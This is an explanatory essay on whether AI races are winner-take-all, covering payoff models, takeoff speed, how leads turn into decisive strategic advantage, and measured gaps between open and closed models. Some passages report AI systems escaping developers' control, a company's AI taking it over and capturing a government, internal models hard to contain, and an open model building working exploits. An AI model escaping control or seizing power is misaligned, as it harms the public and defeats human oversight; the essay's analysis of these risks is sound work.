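# Whether AI races are winner-take-all, and how the answer depends on takeoff speed

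## What makes an AI race winner-take-all?

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build the most capable AI before their rivals do. Whether the race is winner-take-all depends on how much the losers miss out on and how likely the leader is to win. Economists and philosophers have modelled both, borrowing from older work on patent races, arms races and nuclear deterrence.

The leading AI companies are mostly American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia were among those that met the US government in August 2026 to discuss rules for the most advanced models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The same five and xAI signed a White House accord that September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared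 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, companies compete for commercial leadership.

States compete for power, and the main rivals in AI are the United States and China. The US government states its aim in the title of a 2025 White House press statement, *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance*. Critics of a pause in AI development argue that if one country stopped alone, the other would take the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion but also starts from two states competing for supremacy. It justifies leaving everyone else out on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in so few hands.

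Safety work slows a lab because it draws on the same resources as the lab's other work. Gan divides a lab's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Each percentage point taken out of capability research delays the lab by about 0.11 months, or roughly three days, so doubling the safety share by taking compute from capability research would delay it by two to three weeks. Precautions other than research slow a lab too. Roussel and colleagues call safety a "tax on capability", since testing a model's abilities and releasing it in stages both take time.

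### Takeoff: length and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People expect such a period because of a feedback loop in which AI helps with research that produces better AI, which then helps more.

Authors measure takeoff speed between different milestones. Gan measures from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. That takes 18 months in the scenario, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a broader measure, the time from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In January 2023, he forecast that this would take about three years, with another 1 to 12 months to reach AI well beyond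 human ability at nearly every cognitive task. The essayist Scott Alexander described that forecast in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from whether it is continuous. In a discontinuous takeoff, capability jumps without a long run of slightly weaker systems beforehand. A continuous takeoff has no jumps, but it may still be over in months. Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point stands much higher than the point a millimetre away. In Gan's scenario, for example, capability rises smoothly, but the first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

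Strictly, a fast takeoff is a short one, with or without jumps, but older terminology combined speed with discontinuity. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, used "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow takeoff" for a continuous acceleration spread more widely. His test for a slow takeoff was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output was doubling about every 25 years when Alexander explained the test in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval. The blogger Raemon later complained, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), that policymakers who hear "slow" will expect more calendar time. They may well get less, because in a smooth takeoff AI speeds up AI research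 throughout, not only near the end.

Who comes out ahead depends on both whether takeoff is continuous and how long it lasts. After a sudden jump, followers have nothing comparable to what the leader has, while in a short continuous takeoff they have something comparable to what the leader had a few months earlier. Alexander's 2022 essay associates sudden takeoff with a single actor controlling the outcome, and gradual takeoff with ordinary political and economic competition. The link between gradual takeoff and ordinary competition is plausible if takeoff lasts decades, but much less obvious if it lasts 18 months.

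### What winners and losers get

Later models derive their payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will cause no disaster if that team wins. Only the winner's safety level determines the risk of disaster, but a disaster harms every team. Armstrong and colleagues called a team's loss when a rival succeeds "enmity" (*e*). Roussel and colleagues kept the structure, replaced enmity with the winner's advantage *W*, and allowed the loss from a catastrophe to exceed the gain from any victory.

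| Outcome for a racer | Armstrong and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − *e* | 1 − *W* |
| Catastrophe, whoever caused it | 0 | −*C*, where *C* may exceed 1 |

*W* is the share of the value of a safe win that a loser forgoes. The loser gets the full value at *W* = 0, 70% of it at *W* = 0.3, and nothing at *W* = 1. Roussel and colleagues use this one number to represent hostility between the rivals, benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win turns into military advantage. But these factors have different causes. Hostility is an attitude that could change with a government, whereas spill-overs depend on trade, secrecy and how easily others can copy the technology.

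Suppose two evenly matched racers each have a 50 percent chance of winning and run a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues assume for a racing state. Suppose also that *C* = 1. If *W* = 1, a win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average and a loss −0.15, so entering the race is worth 0.275. If *W* = 0.2, a win is worth the same, but a loss is worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.53, so entering is worth 0.615. The risk of catastrophe is the same in both cases, but the gap between winning and losing is 0.85 when *W* = 1 and only 0.17 when *W* = 0.2. When the racers are equally safe, this gap is always *s* times *W*, and it measures how much a racer gains by finishing first.

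The modellers predict what racers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each racer, in which no racer would do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for every racer, with each running risks that it would gladly give up if the others did too.

### Two meanings of one phrase

Roussel and colleagues call a race "winner-takes-all" when *W* = 1, meaning the loser gets nothing. Gan uses "winner-take-all" for a contest in which the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. *W* measures how much a lab loses by not winning, whereas Gan's usage concerns decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.

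A race can have either property without the other. A lead of a hundredth of a second is enough to win a sprint final, so the contest is almost as decisive as a contest can be. But if the organisers pay $1,000 for gold and $950 for silver, *W* is only 0.05. A lottery with a single jackpot is the opposite case, because everyone but the winner gets nothing and skill doesn't improve anyone's chances.

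Gan's calibration describes an AI race with a large winner's advantage and weak decisiveness. Every lab that survives the takeoff keeps a basic enterprise value, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that value. A loser therefore has a quarter of what the winner has, which is *W* = 0.75 in the payoff scheme above. A lead has little effect on who wins. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a full year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent, compared with one in three if all three were level. At κ = 0 the contest is a lottery. As κ grows without limit, it becomes what Gan calls winner-take-all, although losers still keep a quarter of what the winner has.

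Gan chose the value of κ that makes the labs in the model spend half their compute on capability research; none of this was measured in a real market. That choice determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's value, so a big prize with a weak link to speed produces the same behaviour as a smaller prize with a strong one. Seeing companies race hard is therefore not enough to show which kind of winner-take-all they believe in.

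The other two models make a lead decisive in different ways. Roussel and colleagues use a similar curve, in which the odds depend on the capability gap divided by the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, so a smaller lead is enough when uncertainty is lower. With a gap of 0.1 on their scale, the leader wins 62 percent of the time when uncertainty is 0.2, 73 percent when it is 0.1, and more than 99.9 percent when it is 0.01. Armstrong and colleagues score each team by subtracting its safety level from its capability, and the highest score always wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1 and loses to a less capable, less careful team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.2.

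How much safety work reduces a lab's chance of winning depends on the choice of curve. At Gan's κ, doubling the safety budget would delay a lab by two to three weeks and lower its chance against one evenly matched rival from 50 to about 49 percent. In the 2013 model, when two teams are equally capable, the one that takes even slightly more care always loses.

### Did electricity, cars and computers have winners?

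Earlier technologies give some evidence on how much losers forgo. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Alexander, 2023) responds to the argument that any delay to AI would let China win, and considers the case where AI is only as important as electricity, cars or computers. Edison grew rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Benz and Ford also made fortunes, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as their companies do. Many people contributed to the computer, from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates, and chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan. Inventors and their firms profited from being early, but on Alexander's reading, *W* was close to zero for countries.

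Alexander allowed an exception for certain military technologies in wartime, above all the nuclear bomb, which only the United States had for a few years. He reasoned that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and no slightly worse version destroys half a city. Stealth bombers are a matter of degree, and when the United States built them, its rivals had planes that were somewhat less stealthy. He considered AI more like stealth bombers. A competitor two years behind still has a model, though a weaker one, and can advance by stealing or copying the leader's work.

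A fast takeoff would change that. If AI began to improve itself without limit past some threshold, a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival had fusion power and starships. Alexander thought this unlikely while computing power remained the bottleneck, and he did not think it would make racing wise. He expected developers to lose control of a system that rewrote itself many times in a night, because they would have no chance to correct it between rewrites. If they did keep control, he thought there would be so much wealth that the losers would have little cause for complaint. Alexander's fast takeoff therefore makes the contest almost perfectly decisive, but *W* may stay small, and the risk of catastrophe outweighs both.

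The comparison with stealth bombers is persuasive about sudden jumps in capability but sheds little light on the effect of takeoff length. Gan's 18-month path has no threshold or overnight jump, yet a lab three months behind is only about halfway up the capability scale when the leader reaches the top. Its model starts out "slightly worse" than the leader's and ends up much worse.

Readers also objected to the history. One commenter replied that all three technologies had been races and that the losers had suffered for decades. The American advantage in cars lasted from about 1900 into the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. By the second, the German army, unlike the American, had more horses than trucks. Other countries did catch up, but too late to help the people who had to fight in the meantime. This is a good objection, because a *W* that looks negligible after a century may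 have been large over the years the racers cared about.

Alexander asked in return how to tell a country that merely got there first from one that won and then used its victory in a way that made the loser regret losing. Cars show the difficulty. Other readers pointed out that Germany was short of oil and less industrialised than Britain or the United States, so it might have lacked trucks however good its engineers were. Losing the car race may have made Germany do badly in the war, or an economy that was weaker from the start may have caused both. Being first to invent the car was evidently not the lead that mattered, since Karl Benz was German.

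Ding and Dafoe (2021) take a better approach to the problem in *Engines of Power*, by studying how electricity changed military power. They argue against the view that general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, spread quickly and even out the balance of power between countries. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its thin electrical industry kept its forces from making full use of the technology. Its electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To separate this from general backwardness, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period but which had few uses elsewhere. A country held back only by poverty or poor organisation should struggle with both. Their account supports the commenter on the cost of lagging, but it suggests that an industrial base able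 to put electricity to work mattered more than the date of invention. Putting electricity to work took time everywhere. The first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, and the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

In *Open Thread 271* (2023), Alexander partly conceded to his critics. He thanked several of them, pointed readers to Ding and Dafoe, and agreed that any technology with military uses is "more than zero a race", but he kept the comparison with stealth aircraft. He objected to people who argue as if the race had the stakes of a sudden takeoff while dismissing the idea of such a takeoff.

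All these precedents unfolded over decades, long enough for the losers both to suffer and to recover. A takeoff lasting months might leave no time to recover. This suggests that, for a lead of a given length, a shorter takeoff brings the race closer to winner-take-all, a claim on which much of the argument about AI races rests. The claim could be true of decisiveness but false of *W* if a lead of a few months settled who won while leaving the losers comfortable. It could also matter less than it seems if rivals learn from the leader so quickly that no lead lasts even a few months.

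## How does the speed of takeoff turn a lead into dominance?

The best-known argument that a short takeoff favours the leader comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who also worked on the 2013 racing model. He compared the length of the leader's lead with the length of a takeoff, meaning the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project to start will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and perhaps none will ever be far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way.

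A project that completes takeoff alone may gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to dominate everyone else. It might not try to, or it might try and fail.

To gauge how far ahead leaders usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country arrived about 49 months after the first with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with crewed spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. By his definitions, all six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Leads were much longer in the past, and China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years. Bostrom thought that surveillance and globalisation might shorten leads further, but he did not expect them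 to vanish, because if two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

All six were huge engineering programmes, so they may be a poor guide to software. Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions might be closer to AI, since they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. That lead lasted several years, and the academics did not know they were behind.

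The leader can also finish far ahead when two projects' takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The first nine months take the AI from human level to the crossover, his term for the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. The remaining three months take it to strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to make its control permanent by disabling the other projects. He compared the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader reaches the top and starts down the other side.

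### What a fixed lead is worth

Suppose two racers follow the same path, with the follower *L* months behind. The follower always has the capability that the leader had *L* months ago, so the leader's advantage is the capability it gained in the last *L* months, which is large if takeoff is fast.

If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead, the ratio is 1.4 when capability doubles every year, 4 when it doubles every three months and 64 when it doubles every month.

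The same formula shows the effect of takeoff length. Suppose a takeoff multiplies capability by 1,000 at a steady rate and the leader is again six months ahead. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower if takeoff lasts ten years, twice as capable if it lasts five years, and 32 times as capable if it lasts one year. If takeoff lasts six months, the leader is 1,000 times as capable, because it finishes just as the follower begins. Bostrom's simplest case is therefore the end of a continuous scale. The value of a lead depends on what fraction of the takeoff it covers, so a lead can matter even when takeoff lasts much longer than the lead.

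If AI speeds up AI research throughout the takeoff, growth may accelerate rather than doubling at a steady rate. In a common model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth accelerates toward a limit date. Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* describes a similar series of shrinking doubling times. Economic history offers some precedent, since the essay puts the world economy's doubling time in 10,000 BC at about 4,000 years, far longer than today's.

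The simplest such curve makes capability proportional to 1/*u*, where *u* is the number of months left until the limit date. A follower *L* months behind has *u* + *L* months left, so the leader is (*u* + *L*)/*u* times as capable. The table shows the results for a three-month lead, with the leader's capability set to 1 a year before the limit date.

| Months until the leader's limit date | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
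|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 3.9 | 31 |

A year before the limit date, an observer would probably call the two racers nearly equal. Three days before it, the leader is 31 times as capable as the follower, even though neither has slowed down, made a mistake or kept a new secret.

Bostrom worked through a more detailed curve of this type. His AI doubles in capability every 18 months until the crossover, when its contribution to its own improvement becomes significant. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI is a thousand times as capable just under 18 months after the crossover. A leader six months ahead is only 1.26 times as capable as its follower when the leader reaches the crossover, but about 260 times as capable by the time the leader has grown a thousandfold. Bostrom offered the curve as an illustration and noted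 that growth would have to slow as the AI neared physical limits, if not sooner.

In a sudden jump, however, the length of the lead determines how long the advantage lasts and has no effect on its size. If capability multiplies by 1,000 overnight, a leader that is a week ahead is 1,000 times as capable as its follower for a week, and a leader that is a year ahead has the same ratio for a year.

Steeper growth makes the leader's advantage larger but does not make it last longer. The follower will reach the leader's present capability in *L* months, however advanced it is. If growth then levels off, the follower reaches the same level *L* months after the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities falls back to 1. To stay dominant, the leader has to use those months to stop the others from catching up. The ratio it would need to do so depends on weapons, markets and what the others can defend.

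### Dominance without a jump

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could dominate even in a continuous takeoff, contrary to what many people who expect such a takeoff have concluded. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread among many projects. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to dominate the rest.

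He began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. He thought that the Germany of 1939 would have been a heavy favourite against the whole world of about 1910, and that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country has ever had a 30-year lead over all its rivals at once, but one that did could have conquered them. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

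Leads of that size are common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo also expected secrets to be easier to keep during a takeoff than in the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Britain was trying to protect the secrets of a whole economy for decades, though, while an AI company would only have to protect its own for a few years.

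Critics had told him that a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project can use its own private discoveries and everything that anyone has made public. The project with the most private discoveries is then ahead of every other project, even if the others together produce far more, because it can use their public discoveries too.

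In the scenario Kokotajlo considered realistic, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, however, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and reaching his 30-year threshold requires a speed-up of at least 60 times. The threshold comes from great powers with armies and territory. A company starts with neither, so it would presumably need a longer lead.

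### Leads in ideas and leads in months

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he said none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to catch up. In his model, a leader that hoards discoveries builds a growing lead in ideas, and he had assumed that its lead in time would grow as well.

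If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both are on the motorway.

In reality, projects also learn from public research. Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the rest from public sources. Most of the acceleration then helps the leader and its rival equally. The leader's advantage grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks greatly when measured in time.

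If the leader has 120 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a month, the lead is 12 months. If progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 ideas a month and the lead shrinks to 1.2 months. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,200 ideas that the follower lacks.

Faster progress does not change the ratio of capabilities in this example. Suppose that capability doubled every 12 months before the speed-up and every 1.2 months afterwards. The lead and the doubling time have both fallen tenfold, so the ratio, 2^(*L*/*d*), is 2 before and after. The large ratios calculated earlier all depended on the lead staying the same length while growth accelerated, which requires most of the progress to be private.

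The same model can be used to work out how private research must be. A project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has, and public research adds equally to both sides, so only private research widens the gap. If a fraction *p* of each racer's new ideas is private, making progress *m* times faster multiplies the lead in ideas by about *m*^*p* and the lead in months by about *m*^(*p*−1). In the table, the leader starts six months ahead with capability doubling every year, which makes it 1.4 times as capable, and progress then becomes ten times faster.

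| Private share of new ideas | Lead after the speed-up | Ratio of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 months | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.2 months | 2 |
| 50% | 1.9 months | 3 |
| 100% | 6 months | 32 |

If 10 percent of the leader's progress is private, as in Kokotajlo's example, its position barely improves. Even at 50 percent, the leader is only three times as capable as the follower, which is a large commercial advantage but perhaps not enough for conquest. The ratio of their capabilities rises steeply only as the private share approaches 100 percent.

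The correction also applies to Bostrom's argument. His historical leads come from a time when technology moved at a twentieth-century pace. If all the underlying work had gone ten times faster and the leader had hidden no more of it, the four-month gap in satellites would have been about 12 days. It is therefore risky to compare a typical lead from ordinary times with the length of a future takeoff.

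But Bostrom's crossover also gives a reason why the private share might rise. Once an AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, one developer controls the source of most of its progress and need not publish any of that progress. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast. A leader's lead in months could thus shrink during the first part of takeoff and hold steady during the last part, when growth is steepest.

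Bostrom compared imitation to a headwind that slows the leading cyclist more than those sheltered behind, but he doubted that this effect would keep getting stronger as the gap widened. A cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a project that is too far behind may lack the tools it needs to use the leader's discoveries. Replacing staff with AI would also remove a common source of leaks, since rivals could no longer hire away or bribe disgruntled employees.

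Readers of the correction suggested that secrets might also last because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. A company that can keep a secret for a year would then have far more secrets by the end of that year. Kokotajlo agreed and said that something like this had been behind his original argument, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. A company that refuses to sell its innovations to keep them secret also gives up revenue, and competitors that sell theirs may use the money to overtake it.

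One reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was crude. The answer is yes if every batch of new ideas doubles capability, because the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's then depends only on how many batches the follower is missing. But nobody has shown that military or economic power increases with ideas this regularly. Kokotajlo said he would like to see data on whether the lead needed for conquest has shortened as invention has sped up.

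### Nearly equal rivals

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds argues against dominance on the grounds that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. If a group could raise enough money to build AI capable of taking over the world, he argued, another group would have had good reason to raise half as much six months earlier and build a weaker but still enormously profitable AI. Rivals seeking military power could likewise have spent less, armed themselves sooner and used that advantage against the eventual leader.

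According to Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, runners-up in a slow takeoff would have almost equally capable AI and could resist the leader fairly effectively. They would soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader would by then have moved on. The page also quotes Christiano's view that a group that heavily restricts its AI for safety could not do anything decisive with it in such a world. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up. They thought an outcome with several powers would stay closer to the existing balance of power and be less exposed to any single failure, but they were not sure it would be better overall.

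Another of Christiano's reasons was the small size of a single project relative to the rest of the world. In the discussion that Grace hosted in 2014, he argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have only a modest share of world output even at 10,000 times. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if it took most of the world by surprise. If AI research turned out to matter far more than anyone had realised, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90 percent. He thought this unlikely, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

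Christiano's argument is strongest for the early and middle parts of a takeoff. He expects doubling times to shrink, so by the end of even a continuous takeoff, a rival three months behind may no longer be nearly equal to the leader. Rivals would then have to rely on the money, weapons and alliances they had built up earlier, or on public research that had shortened the lead.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against Christiano that similar technology does not guarantee similar power. Chimpanzees, he argued, have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. A nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average looks almost identical to one in which each produces 1.001, but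 the chain reaction dies out in the first and keeps growing in the second. A follower a few months behind could likewise have nearly every component of the leader's technology and almost none of its power.

Christiano replied that a threshold of this kind would first be crossed slowly. If one system could improve itself explosively within a day, an earlier and weaker system could have done so within a month, and the earlier system would have taken off first. He also thought that big jumps happen mainly in neglected fields, as when a large laboratory takes on a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected AI to be attracting trillions of dollars by the time it was close to transforming the world, and that much investment would leave few easy gains for a single company to find.

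Yudkowsky did not think heavy spending would be enough. The money could go to the wrong approaches, and one group might spend a billion dollars on the right one before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile both came from small efforts at the edge of large fields. A company that invested first in the right approach would have a long lead, but its rivals would look just as advanced by any ordinary measure.

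Christiano's argument is stronger where everyone is improving the same kind of system and can see what works. Secrecy makes Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible, since rivals cannot copy a method they do not know about. Even then, the leading company might gain nothing, because Yudkowsky expects the first such system to escape its developers' control and kill everyone.

Both could also be right about different periods. Issawiki describes a takeoff that is gradual until AI is almost as generally capable as a person, then becomes sudden at some threshold. Society would have years of warning, and rivals would be close together for most of that time, but neither would protect the followers after the threshold if the new kind of AI were much better than their existing systems.

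### What remained of Kokotajlo's case

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that, once corrected, it supported almost the opposite claim: the more widely a takeoff is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He still thought dominance was more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid change.

One of his reasons was that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had believed. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. His doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, political campaigning and perhaps some dirty tricks, all made more effective by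 AI, rather than going to war with it. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems had already taken it over. On this route, the company's budget relative to the world's armies matters much less than Christiano's comparison implies.

Kokotajlo also admitted that his corrected model did not fit his reading of history. The model predicts that faster progress will erode leads, but he saw rapid takeovers and growing concentrations of power throughout the past. He thought that one man could have come to rule the world in the twentieth century if events had gone slightly differently. He did not resolve the contradiction. Political skill and luck might explain some of it, since neither depends on having more ideas than a rival.

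His last reason was that research might be very unevenly distributed. If a single company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. In the table's 30 percent row, both racers have private research. Suppose instead that two companies start level, and that one does 30 percent of all the research in secret while the other has only the public 70 percent. If progress speeds up tenfold over three years, the secretive company finishes about five months ahead, and five months of progress at the new pace would have taken about four years at the old one. The lead would be smaller if the rival also had private research.

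## How long are today's leads, and how short might takeoff be?

A lead matters in proportion to the share of the takeoff it covers. Leads are easier to measure than the length of a takeoff, because developers release their models on known dates and outsiders can run the same tests on all of them. Analysts pay especially close attention to the gap between closed models, which companies offer only as a service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run.

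### How far behind are the followers?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) pairs each major open-weight model with the first public closed model that had scored at least as well on an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

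The three-month figure depends partly on when the lag is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The other open models that Raschka lists were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Ergo) behind when they were released.

The method also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but the race depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are the same only if the follower takes the same path at the same pace. A follower that is short of chips may need much longer than three months.

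Trend lines are a poor guide to whether followers will catch up. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in the shrinking gap on a related index and projected that it would reach zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka found a gap of three months. Dborin had not taken the forecast seriously, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

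Most other estimates fall between three and seven months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In Mozilla's fit, the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. The task length of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, the gap would close in about 11 months, but Dborin's line is a reason not to count on that.

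The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of date. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. This is probably partly because developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity than Epoch's average for general capability. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates.

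In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on Epoch's index. That is close to the six months assumed in *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario. But several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch's average lag for open-weight models on the same index is only four months. The estimate can apparently shift by three months depending on which models and dates are compared.

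The leading American companies are probably closer to one another than this. In the ranking Mozilla reproduces for September 1, 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, so the closed models behind the leader trailed it by less than the open models did. The order can also change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted in spring 2026 that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in revenue.

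### Models that companies hold back

All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on April 7.

The delay may have grown since then. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

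The real lead is the public gap plus the time the leader holds back its best model before release, minus any similar delay by the follower. If the leader waits six weeks and the follower releases at once, a public gap of three months means a real lead of four and a half months. If the leader waits six months, the real lead is nine months. A leader that becomes more cautious about releases will therefore seem to be losing ground, even if its real lead has not changed. Meanwhile, it can use its unreleased models for its own research, where they would matter most in a takeoff.

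### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Followers catch up partly by learning from the leader. They can read its papers, although published work often leaves out important details. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A follower can also train its own model to imitate a stronger one's answers. This requires little more than a customer account, but it works only on models the leader has released. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge of which approaches worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed.

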